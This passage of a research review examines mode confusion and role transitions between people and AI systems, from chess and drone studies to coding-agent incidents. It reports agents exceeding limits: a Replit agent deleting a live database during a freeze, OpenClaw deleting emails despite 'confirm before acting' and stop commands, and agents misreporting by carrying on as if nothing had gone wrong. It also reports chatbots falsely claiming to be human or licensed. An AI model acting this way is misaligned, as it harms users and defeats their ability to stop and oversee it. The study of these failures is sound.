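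In a 2004 experiment by David Kaber and Mica Endsley, the level of automation mainly affected how well people understood the situation, while the share of time under automation mainly affected their workload. Switching to manual work occasionally may therefore keep people occupied without doing much to restore their understanding.

### A chess partner that changes jobs

*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports what people did when they could switch roles with an AI during a game. Most research on delegation relies instead on people's answers about what they would hand over to an AI. In the study, 21 members of a chess club played a version of hand-and-brain chess with an AI partner. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" chooses a move with a piece of that type.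 Before each move, the player chose one role and the AI took the other.

The AI was Maia, a chess engine that is trained to predict human moves and makes human-like mistakes. It played at the level of an average club player throughout, but the experimenters did not tell the players how strong it was. A webcam tracked where the players looked.

Players switched roles on 405 of the 1,167 moves, or about 35%. In interviews, they often said they became the hand when they had too many options and wanted the AI to narrow them down. They became the brain when they wanted to limit the damage the AI could do. One player said an early AI move that lost a knight had made them cautious. Others chose a role on an easy turn to see whether the AI would find the obvious move.

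The measurements only partly fit these accounts. They exclude the first move of each game and positions already won or lost.

| Average | Player switched roles | Player kept the same role |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of gaze before choosing (entropy) | 5.04 | 4.78 |
| Vertical spread of gaze before choosing | 633 pixels | 563 pixels |
| Loss from the move that followed | 79 hundredths of a pawn | 60 hundredths of a pawn |

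Players looked around the board more before a switch, as if they were unsure. But switches and other turns did not differ significantly in how critical the position was by a standard measure, or in how much surprise software detected in players' faces. How difficult the player found a position seems to have mattered more than how difficult it was by an objective measure.

Moves were worse after a switch. Switching may have caused this, since deciding who should do what takes effort, and one player described being the brain as "double thinking". But players may also have switched when they were already confused, in which case they would have played badly in either role. The study can't separate these explanations because switches weren't randomly assigned.

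Nargund and colleagues also trained a model to predict switches from players' gaze, the time they had taken, their recent choices and the position on the board. They tested it on players whose data was not used in training. Given one moment before a switch and one before a player kept the same role, the model would rate a switch as more likely at the first moment 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About half of the switches it predicted did not happen, and it missed 44% of the switches that did.

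In the paper's comparison, the board position contributed more to this result than gaze did, although the paper presents gaze as an important part of it. A model that used only the position scored 61%, while one that used only gaze and timing scored 51%, barely better than guessing. Adding the other information to the position may have helped a little.

A system that changed roles automatically on such predictions would often do so when the player did not want it to. Nargund and colleagues recommend using the predictions only to suggest a change. They cite earlier research in which badly timed or unwelcome changes by the system reduced people's trust in it or their sense of control.

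The experiment could not produce ordinary mode confusion, because players chose their role each time and always knew it, but some still misjudged their AI partner. One player thought the AI's moves were getting "worse and worse" and became convinced that it was playing badly on purpose, although its settings never changed. This player perceived a change that had not happened, which is the reverse of a silent autonomy shift. If an AI reliably reported its real changes, people could take silence to mean that nothing had changed, which might prevent some of these mistakes too.

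### Making the hand-off a stage of its own

Most switches between manual and automatic operation are instantaneous. *Teaming up with information agents* (van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht, 2021) describes a pattern called *phased autonomy*, which adds a handover phase between the two modes. The person does the task by hand and chooses to pass it to the machine, and both then spend some time on the transfer. While the machine works, the person keeps a little attention on it to be ready to take the task back.

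The pattern resembles the three-step exchange between pilots. Its drawback is that a person who must be ready to take over is never entirely free to do something else. To test such patterns, Van Diggelen and colleagues built a tool for intelligence analysts with manual, autonomous and collaborative modes. They described the tool but reported no results.

*Human–AI Handovers* (2026) proposes four states for a team: the person leads, the AI leads, they lead together, or either can halt the work. The team changes state in response to four kinds of trigger, including a rise in risk and evidence that the AI now predicts much better than the person. A timer forces a human review if the team stays in one state too long, and a log records every change with its reason.

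The proposal uses different thresholds for entering and leaving a state, which should keep the roles from switching rapidly back and forth. For example, the AI might take the lead when its predictions are 10 percentage points more accurate than the person's, and give it back only when the advantage falls below 5. But at an advantage of 7 points, either party could be leading, depending on what happened earlier. A person who knows the rule and the current advantage still can't tell who is in charge, much as Degani couldn't tell from the cruise control's switches whether it would take over. To address this, the paper's scheme would need a display that shows the state directly.

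The log would help an investigator work out afterwards who was leading, but it would do little for someone confused at the time. The framework includes ten testable predictions, but it remains a proposal until researchers test them.

### Announcing the mode

Advice on what to display has become more detailed since the cockpit studies. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives designers fourteen rules of thumb. Under the rule on modes, a system should show its current mode, how it works in that mode, what goals it pursues there, and what conditions will make it change to another. Most mode displays show only the current mode. On the bridge drone, an icon meaning SHARED would have shown the operator that the AI pilot was involved, but not that it would stay at least five metres from the pier or that strong gusts had switched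 it on.

Even a complete display can show only the mode that the software has detected. *Human–AI Handovers* describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. When operators typed a certain sequence quickly, the software didn't detect that the machine was in the wrong mode, and the operators had no way to tell. Jalaeian and colleagues have a separate rule that a display should let people see when the automation has misread the situation, even if the automation can't detect the error. One way is to show the automation's data beside other information about the same situation.

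Two more rules are that people must be able to take full control, and that they must have enough time and few enough other duties to do so. Jalaeian and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The rule about workload is useful because an override button doesn't help someone who is too busy to notice that they need it. But the rule about full control has exceptions. In the Michigan emergency steering experiment, drivers who could easily overpower the automation often spoiled a correct swerve.

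Jalaeian and colleagues drew the rules from 120 articles and revised them twice using practitioners' comments. Eight practitioners used an early version to assess five designs, and another thirteen each assessed two technologies. Such feedback can make the rules clearer and easier to apply. Jalaeian and colleagues did not measure whether people make fewer mistakes with systems that follow the rules, and they call for tests of this.

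Engineers in safety-critical fields also need rules they can write into a specification. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 existing requirements for human-robot teams into 21 groups, starting from a NASA standard that already covers notification of mode changes. Engineers could use the groups to check a specification for missing requirements. But a system can meet a notification requirement without anyone noticing the notification, as happened with Boeing's green boxes.

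### One pilot and up to fifteen drones

A pilot who supervises a fleet of drones has to follow many roles at once, because one drone may need manual control while the others fly themselves. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for this, in which the pilot wears a mixed-reality headset and sees a miniature model of the buildings under inspection, with the drones moving around it. Each drone can inspect a building automatically, follow a route that the pilot edits on the model, or fly under the pilot's manual control.

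When the pilot takes over a drone, that drone turns yellow on the model and a flat map, and two text panels show "Manual". The pilot can fly only one drone by hand at a time. The rest continue automatically, and can return home or hold their position if they have a serious problem.

In early versions of the interface, selecting a drone made the whole view turn, zoom in and follow it. Pilots were ready to fly it sooner, but they complained of losing sight of the rest of the mission, so Xu and colleagues switched to a gentler zoom. An interface that helps someone take over one machine can evidently make them lose track of all the others.

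Six experienced drone pilots tested the final design in a simulator. Each flew three seven-minute missions, with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The experimenters paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked questions, such as how many drones had stopped and why.

| Average | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
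| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (10-point scale) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a pilot can manage about 5 to 10 drones. The lower figure looks safer for noticing faults, because most of the loss in awareness of the drones' status had happened by 10 drones. One licensed pilot agreed, calling 5 comfortable and 10 "pushing it". The drop in points covered at 15 drones is weaker evidence of overload, because the site had only 532 inspection points. If each point counted once, 15 drones could not have averaged more than about 35 each.

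The pilots' own role changed with the size of the fleet. With 5 drones, they planned routes and intervened often, but with 15, most left the drones alone until an alert sounded. No mode on the display showed this change, even though the pilots were supervising the automation much less.

The pilots liked the interface, and Xu and colleagues say it clarifies changes of control mode. The experiment gives only limited support for that claim because it had no comparison with an ordinary display, and six pilots are too few for precise figures. The simulator also lacked the communication delays of real flights, which would probably lower the number of drones one person can handle.

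### Teammate or tool?

All this work treats the machine as something like a colleague, which some researchers think is a mistake. The best-known critic, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, asks in *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his writing on the subject, whether designers can deliver the perfect teammate or whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". Users who think of an AI as a teammate may expect it to understand a hint or share a concern, and some may even take it for a human.

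Shneiderman prefers what he calls tele-bots to AI teammates. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* describes tele-bots as mobile, dexterous machines that extend a person's reach into remote places, whereas an AI teammate is meant to behave as much like a cooperating human as possible. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high degrees of both automation and human control, and rejects the idea that more automation must mean less control.

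Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that designers should start from interdependence. When a person's next step depends on what a robot is doing, and vice versa, one-way commands are not enough. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* adds that people who treat AI as a static tool fail to use much of what it can do. The paper also concedes that an AI cannot be wholly responsible for a decision, which makes it an unusual teammate.

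Gao and colleagues take a middle position, in which AI can be a teammate but people lead the team and make the critical decisions. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the debate "quite sterile" and suggest thinking of the machine as a sidekick.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "teammate". A tool under human command still has to be predictable, accept direction and show what it is doing, which covers a good part of what Klein and colleagues asked for. The crew at Nagoya needed those things from their autopilot, even though it wasn't called a teammate. The two sides differ more over whether a machine should take the initiative by negotiating over goals or changing its own role. Shneiderman's approach would sharply limit such initiative, while two-way coordination requires some of it.

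A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues summarise, found that people and AI working together did not on average outperform the better of the two working alone. They showed gains when creating content but did less well when making decisions. The result is a reason not to assume that a team will beat its best member, but the meta-analysis did not compare AI designed as a teammate with AI designed as a tool.

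Studies of teams are a little more relevant. Gao and colleagues report that, in work by Mustafa Demir and colleagues (2017), teams with an AI member matched teams of non-expert people but not expert human teams. They also report that human-AI teams respond more slowly than human teams to unforeseen events. These findings predate today's AI agents, which communicate much better, so the gap may have narrowed.

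The evidence on initiative is more useful, though thin. Calhoun's review favours letting people decide when roles change, which supports Shneiderman, while the fighter aircraft's collision system shows that a machine sometimes has to act first. The chess players' experience supports both sides. The player who suspected sabotage had read a human motive into a program, which is the kind of error Shneiderman fears. But the AI could communicate only by naming a piece or making a move, and several players struggled to work out what it was trying to do and needed it to communicate more, whatever they called it.

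## AI agents: unseen changes in what the system may do

A Boeing 737 has a fixed list of modes and displays codes for the active ones, so a pilot who loses track of the mode can look it up. An AI agent has no such list. What it may do at a given moment depends on its permission settings, instructions its user has written in ordinary language, state saved from earlier sessions, and which of its tools it uses. Any of these can change during a task without the screen showing it.

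Software enforces a rule that blocks a command, but a written instruction is only part of the text that the agent's language model reads, and the model may not follow it. The instruction can also be lost when a coding agent "compacts" a long session by replacing the earlier conversation with a summary. The agent's autonomy then changes without notice and without anyone having chosen the change. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and counted lost instructions among the causes in 28. A better model alone would not solve this, because the model no longer has the instruction.

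Airlines train pilots on a specific aircraft, but anyone can start using an agent. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tried out a survey that described autonomy using Feng and colleagues' five levels, from operator to observer. Even professional developers found the levels difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers switched to a plain scale running from close supervision to independent work.

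### Thirty episodes

Ting Yan's *Losing and Reclaiming Control* examines what such users believed and what the software did. Yan searched the public pages where people report problems with the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI. A script ranked 1,161 reports, and Yan screened 106 and reconstructed 30 episodes in which something the agent did, or a change in its controls, differed from what the user expected.

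In 12 episodes, the user's "perceived control contract", the boundary they were relying on, came from documented behaviour; in five, from a control they had configured; in five, from an instruction they had written; and in one, from the agent's past behaviour. The other seven reports did not state a basis. Users almost never said which of these the software would enforce.

Yan sorted the gaps between the contract and the software's behaviour into four kinds.

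| Kind of gap | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear enforcement: the control existed, but the user could not see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 | Safety rules in a project folder loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool. It used another, and a corrupted file reached the backups. |
| Unseen capability: the user did not know the agent could do something | 5 | A user's sign-in email address turned up in ten saved code changes. |
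| Soft instruction treated as hard: the user relied on a written instruction as if software enforced it | 5 | A user asked to see a list before the agent deleted old notes. The agent deleted thousands of current ones. |
| Broken hard control: the user understood the control correctly, but it failed | 3 | An agent deleted a branch of code twice, although the tool listed the user's 14 rules against dangerous commands as active. |

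No report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began. Users noticed during the action in nine episodes, afterwards but before further effects in five, and only after damage in 16. Early detection would rarely appear in these reports, because a user who spots a problem in time usually has no incident to report. Damage also makes a report more likely, which probably inflates the last figure.

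Zhong and colleagues found that 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, among reports where this was known. This is consistent with Yan's figures because the harm had already happened by then. Users could not count on the agent to alert them, since it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that recorded its reaction.

Users who stepped in often failed to contain the problem. They contained it fully in six episodes, partly in eight, and not at all in another eight. In five they did not try, and in three the outcome is unknown. One user typed "STOP" when an agent began making edits nobody had asked for. The agent stopped editing, but then reversed its changes with a command that can destroy unsaved work, without checking whether there was any. In another episode, one part of the system displayed an error for a change that another part had already completed. The user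 naturally tried again, which created duplicate work.

### What the users saw

In one episode, a "demo mode" for screen sharing also switched off the user's project permissions and "hooks", which are checks that run automatically when the agent acts. They stayed off for three days, while the tool's diagnostic showed no problem. Ford's BlueCruise also changes mode as a side effect of something the driver does, but the car displays an alert.

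Users can also believe an agent has more permission than it does. In Codex Desktop, some users had given the agent full access and set it never to ask for approval. When it tried to delete files they had explicitly told it to delete, the app blocked the deletion with the message "blocked by policy". A hidden setting for each task was overriding the visible global one. The message didn't identify the rule, and because approval was set to "never", users had no way to approve the deletion. One user took the app's code apart to find out which setting applied. The block did less harm than an unwanted deletion would have, but it left users in much the same position as the pilots who pressed one button after another and could not leave approach mode.

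Other Codex Desktop users resumed an interrupted task and saw an old point in the conversation displayed as the latest. Their later work was still on the disk, but they could easily have repeated it. The software had saved a usage figure as 82.0 instead of a whole number, could not read that record, and lost its place in the history. Developers merged a fix in September 2026, but it did not repair histories that were already stuck, so users had to edit the saved files by hand. The agent's permissions had not changed, but the users were wrong about the state of the work, which they also need to know before letting an agent continue.

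### How far the thirty episodes go

Yan chose well-documented cases, so readers cannot infer from the counts how often these failures happen or which product is worse. Yan coded the cases alone and never did a planned second pass to check the coding's consistency. Yan was still finding new kinds of fault when the reading stopped. Most of the explanations rest on the user's account or on someone reproducing the problem, although Yan confirmed three in the source code and a maintainer confirmed a fourth.

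Yan counts 17 cases of unclear enforcement and three broken controls, and concludes that more reliable controls would not have fixed most of the failures, because the controls worked as designed but users could not see what they covered. However, one of the 17, the frozen history, was an ordinary software fault. The folder rules are also debatable, since the user had relied on documented behaviour. A second coder might have classed several more controls as broken. The distinction matters less to the user than to the developer, because the screen gave no warning in either case.

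### A larger record of incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, covered far more cases in less detail. They searched two public databases of AI incidents, checked 950 candidates against news reports and other sources, and kept 695. They developed a list of 12 kinds of failure from a random 200 of these, revising it over more than sixteen rounds before using it to classify the rest. An incident could count under several kinds.

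Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents to test the categories. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the kinds of failure and was 0.95 for the level of autonomy. The categories are therefore reasonably reliable, which nobody has yet shown for Yan's.

Wang and colleagues called autonomy low when the user took part in each step, as with most chatbots, and high when the agent led and the user only delegated, approved or watched. Three of their categories are directly relevant to role transitions. Each percentage below is a share of all incidents at the stated level of autonomy.

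| Kind of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility: users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but too late to stop | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Intervention or hand-off failure: an attempt to stop the agent or pass control to a person does not work | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |

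Late intervention stands out in these counts. In one incident, a Cursor coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. By comparison, a Level 3 car must normally give its driver at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. Some of the contrast between high-autonomy incidents and the others follows from the definitions, because an agent that works alone between check-ins gives people fewer chances to interrupt it. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so differences in products and press coverage may have contributed. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of the counts.

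Their search also missed some incidents. When they checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over, 23 qualified, which suggests that about 230 are missing. The 23 fit the existing categories, so the list of failure categories is probably more complete than the collection of incidents.

All 12 kinds of failure appear at both levels of autonomy, but this isn't enough to support Wang and colleagues' inference that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form a failure takes rather than whether one happens. Each kind could still be much rarer or milder at one level, and a database of incidents cannot settle this because it leaves out all the uses where nothing went wrong. They make a sounder, more modest point that what a user can see, stop or undo depends on how a company sets up the agent as well as on the model inside it.

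### A deleted database and a deleted inbox

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software platform Replit deleted a company's live database during a freeze on all code and actions. The company's founder, who was using the agent, had declared the freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent later wrote that it had deleted the database "without permission".

The "freeze" existed only as an instruction, though the word suggests a lock and the founder had treated it as one. Wang and colleagues describe such a prohibition as a request that the agent weighs against other requests and can override.

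The second case involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can handle email and files. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts that an AI safety researcher had told the agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox. According to Wang and colleagues, the researcher, a director of alignment at Meta, sent several stop commands from a phone, but none worked. By the time the researcher reached the computer and shut the program down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

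By then the director could see exactly what the agent was doing, so mode awareness was not the problem. The director's phone could give the agent instructions but could not halt the program. The crew at Nagoya had also known which mode they were in but could not get out of it. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in other cases, where people who regained control generally did so from outside, through a second device or an administrator. In one case, police entered a flat and unplugged a smart speaker.

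### An email sent without a preview

People can also object when an agent does what they asked. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. One was to draft and send an email to a professor, which went to a test account. The agent sent it without showing a preview, and all 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task.

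On a five-point scale, the students' wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Their trust was 3.10 for the email and at least 3.80 for the other tasks. High stakes alone did not produce this reaction, since the students were relaxed about letting the agent pick the correct version of a graded assignment. That was probably because they could check the file before submitting it, whereas it is too late to check an email once it has been sent.

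Pochampally and colleagues use "delegation regret" to describe the reaction of a user who accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without asking. They distinguish this from automation surprise, which they treat as confusion about what a system did. The two overlap under the broader definition of automation surprise, which requires only an unexpected action. For instance, eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a schedule as a file.

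The email is a harder case, because sending it was part of the task. One student had told the agent to send it and still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. So it seems misleading to say, as the researchers do, that the agent went beyond what students had authorised. The students wanted control back for the final step and had not realised they needed to say so. They also rated the result lowest for the email, so some of their discomfort may have been about its quality. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, which makes the tasks harder to compare.

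Asked which safeguards they wanted, 15 students chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. Both depend on people reading them.

### Approval as a habit

In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without looking closely. These included running destructive commands and reading passwords or other sensitive files. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly less likely to do this (61%, compared with 67% of the rest), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

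Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports, and quick approval is sensible when an action is familiar and harmless. But 21% often approved even requests to read sensitive files without close review.

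*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines how people review code written by agents. As reviewers approved more of this code, they wrote 28% fewer comments. The paper considers justified trust, a growing backlog and habit as explanations. It favours habit, arguing that reviewers with justified trust would approve more code but inspect it just as closely. That argument is weak, since reviewers with good reason to trust an agent would reasonably spend less time checking its code, and better code needs fewer comments.

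The explanation matters because some software may learn from a user's past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeatedly clicking "allow" may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Those clicks should not count as evidence that the user wants the same answer next time.

People may keep supervising an agent even when they stop approving each action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites usage data from Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In effect, they were moving from management by consent to management by exception. This can work for a slow task that someone is watching, but it offers no protection against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

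### Deciding in advance

Setting rules beforehand should reduce the number of prompts and let people make decisions without hurrying. Yan tested this on 113 people with no professional software background, who supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the tasks required, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

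One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions automatically and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Average | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
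|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Participants who set their own rules blocked the least, though after correction for multiple comparisons, only their difference from the group asked to approve every action was statistically reliable. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The group asked to approve every action allowed only 40%. Participants with their own rules still felt about as much in control as the others.

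Yan decided which actions counted as excessive, and participants may have disagreed. For example, almost everyone allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without that call, the approval rates would be 61% for people with their own rules and 32% for those who reviewed every action, so the pattern does not depend on it.

It is less clear why people who set their own rules approved more. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment was not designed to test this. The stakes were also imaginary, and people might be stricter with their own bank accounts. Still, the result suggests that "ask" may be less cautious than some designers assume, because it postpones the decision to a moment when people may decide less carefully.

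### Making limits visible and mistakes reversible

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* ends with three design requirements, which Yan offers as ideas to test. One is that an interface should show what enforces a permission, which actions it covers, how long it lasts and what can switch it off. This would have helped the user in demo mode. But a complete account could be long, and developers already struggled with a list of five levels. A display can also be wrong, as it was for the 14 rules shown as "active". Yan also recommends a record showing that a check ran when the agent acted, which would be better evidence than a list of settings.

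Yan's second requirement is that a stop should have a visible and lasting result that clearly distinguishes completed actions from cancelled ones. This resembles the spoken exchange between pilots, in which the second pilot's answer confirms that the message arrived. If OpenClaw had normally confirmed each stop, the Meta director would have known from its silence to run to the computer sooner. Saving the rest of the emails would still have required a stop command that the software enforced.

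Third, a recovery feature should show what it restores. Before offering a "Continue" button, it should show which steps it will repeat and separate restoring the conversation from restoring files or outside systems.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them and keeps snapshots so that the agent can undo its own mistakes. They gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the agents detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they stayed in the staging area, where a user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the ordinary system (99%) and interrupted the user less.

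This is the most encouraging result for any of the proposals, because it does not rely on someone reading every prompt. But it still relies on the final review, and a person who approves prompts out of habit may well approve a list of changes the same way. A file system also cannot recall an email or make a leaked password secret again. Among the reports Zhong and colleagues collected where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent.

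Wang and colleagues argue that users also need options between handing over everything and approving every step. Some products already have such controls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask users to approve a whole plan, request one specific extension of their access, or ask for help when their confidence is low.

Each of these has a weakness known from older systems. Someone approving a plan may check it only against the original request, as pilots did in Olson and Sarter's study, and miss what the agent has added. An agent that asks only when it is unsure will not ask when it is confidently wrong. Granting a specific extension seems best suited to preventing unnoticed changes in what the agent may do, because the person learns of the change when it happens. But the grant should expire with the task so that it doesn't stay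 in effect after the person has forgotten it.

As another compromise, Yan suggests giving users a short countdown in which to cancel a reversible action, and a chance to undo it afterwards. This would be management by exception, limited to cases where missing the countdown does little harm. The agent would still have to ask before doing anything irreversible, which is roughly the limit the students set, so the software would need to recognise irreversible actions. Yan built a prototype that uses the names and descriptions of an agent's tools to sort them by their consequences. In a test of "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have.

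## When people cannot tell whether a human or an AI acted

Someone who starts an AI agent knows that it is working, but their colleagues and customers may see only a message or a changed setting with a person's name on it. In their study of 695 AI incidents, Wang and colleagues describe how such people can be unsure whether they are dealing with a human or an AI, what role it has, and whose authority it is acting under.

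Suppose an online shop's payment system fails at night and four engineers discuss the problem in a group chat. An account called Alex posts that the payment server has stopped responding.

If the engineers think Alex is a person, they will probably assume that Alex is watching the server and has read the warning in the chat not to restart it until a backup finishes. But Alex is an AI that reads only messages addressed to it, so it misses the warning.

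Engineers who know that Alex is an AI may still be wrong about its role. If they think it repairs faults when it only reports them, everyone waits for a repair that isn't coming. If they don't know that it also repairs faults, they may start a second repair that interferes with the first.

Now suppose Alex restarts the server using the account of an engineer named Priya. The log shows Priya's name, so the others assume Priya thought the restart was safe, and they phone Priya to stop it. Priya is asleep and knows nothing about it. Locking Priya's account might stop Alex, but it would also shut out an engineer they need.

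People who know which of their teammates are human can still be unsure about other things, such as who has control. Everyone on the bridge of the USS John S. McCain was human, but the crew lost track of which console controlled the steering.

### Recognising an AI in a group chat

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice that a teammate is an AI. (Lixiang Yan, who led this work, is not the Yan who reconstructed the coding-agent episodes.) The analysis covered 905 people in 572 groups of three. Each group had ten minutes to discuss one of three tasks by text: ranking salvaged items after a winter plane crash, deciding whom a self-driving car should save, or inventing a film plot.

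Every group member appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. Some groups contained one or two AI agents, but the experimenters did not tell participants this was possible. An agent checked the chat roughly every 25 seconds and spoke about half the time. It made occasional small mistakes, and the experimenters instructed it not to reveal that it was an AI.

Participants correctly identified 30.8% of their AI teammates. They also mistook 27.6% of their human teammates for AI, so their judgments were a very poor guide to which teammates were AI.

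*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,572 of these judgments, made by 786 people.

| Participants' judgment | AI teammates (685) | Human teammates (887) |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 217 (32%) | 245 (28%) |
| "Human" | 358 (52%) | 495 (56%) |
| "Not sure" | 110 (16%) | 147 (17%) |

The standard measure of how well people tell two things apart is d′. It converts the two "AI" percentages into positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other:

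d′ = z(0.317) − z(0.276) ≈ −0.476 + 0.595 ≈ 0.12

A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell humans from AI. The 95% confidence interval, −0.007 to 0.257, includes 0, so participants may have had no such ability. People who knew more about AI did no better.

The 2026 paper appears to reanalyse the 2025 data after excluding some participants, so it should not count as a second experiment. Its 905 participants did the same tasks in groups of the same sizes and mistook the same percentage of humans for AI.

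Participants tended to judge a teammate human if the replies were slow and conversational, which helps explain their mistakes. A conversational style was actually one of the strongest signs of an AI, and the AI agents were, if anything, slower to reply. A statistical model given the wording and timing of the messages identified the AI in 95.3% of groups that had exactly one, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

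This comparison is unfair to the participants. The model had learned from labelled conversations with the same agents and only had to choose one of three members, whereas the participants had a single conversation and did not know how many AIs to expect. The result shows that the messages contained clues, but not that people could easily learn to use them, or that the same clues would reveal a different AI.

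The AI agents also affected the groups they joined. Some had instructions to be supportive and others to be contrarian. Compared with all-human groups, a single contrarian AI lowered psychological safety (how safe people feel speaking up) by 0.67 standard deviations and discussion quality by 0.86. A supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59. However, in the ranking task, people with a contrarian AI improved their own answers more than people in all-human groups did.

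No human played the contrarian for comparison, so much of this may come from having a disagreeable teammate, whether human or AI. Yan, Han and colleagues also argue that disclosure would not be enough, because the effects persisted after they controlled for how well each participant recognised AI. But they never told participants which teammates were AI, and someone who guesses correctly is in a different position from someone who has been told.

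Neither paper measured mode confusion. Participants never had to predict a teammate's next action, take over its work or stop it. We can only infer from these papers that people who can't recognise an AI will also wrongly assume that it heard a warning or that they can phone it. The inference seems reasonable for strangers typing to each other, but colleagues who have met have other ways to tell who is human.

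### Stepping in for a teammate

A Berlin experiment came closer to measuring intervention. In *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams*, Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues (2026) gave each participant a segment of a team's work and also let them watch their teammates' segments and step in. All the teammates were algorithms that behaved the same way, but the experimenters presented them either as artificial or with human-like cues.

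People put about one-third less effort into making up for teammates who seemed human. The difference appeared both when participants received a fixed payment and when their team competed against others.

Getu and colleagues say this fits a model in which people get less satisfaction from helping a teammate who seems human. That is slightly surprising, and other explanations are possible. People may expect a human to correct their own mistakes, or may worry that interfering would offend them.

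Whatever the reason, the finding suggests a risk for real teams, where an engineer who thinks a stalled job belongs to a person may leave it alone longer than one who knows it belongs to a program. However, the experiment measured effort, not whether participants misunderstood what a teammate was doing.

### Eighty-eight incidents

Of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues classified, 88 (13%) involved an "unclear agent role", their category for all three kinds of uncertainty. The AI had low autonomy in 63 of these and high autonomy in 25. Like the study's other counts, these don't show how common the problem is.

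When autonomy was low, people were usually confused because a chatbot made false claims about itself. Some chatbots on Meta's AI Studio offered therapy and invented licence numbers. Another chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to get there.

When AI systems had more autonomy, the people misled were often bystanders. A bot built on the language model GPT-3 answered questions on Reddit for about a week, and readers upvoted its comments as if a person had written them. An engineer eventually identified it as a bot. Because readers expected other contributors to be human, no one had to make a false statement for them to be misled.

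### "Sam" from customer support

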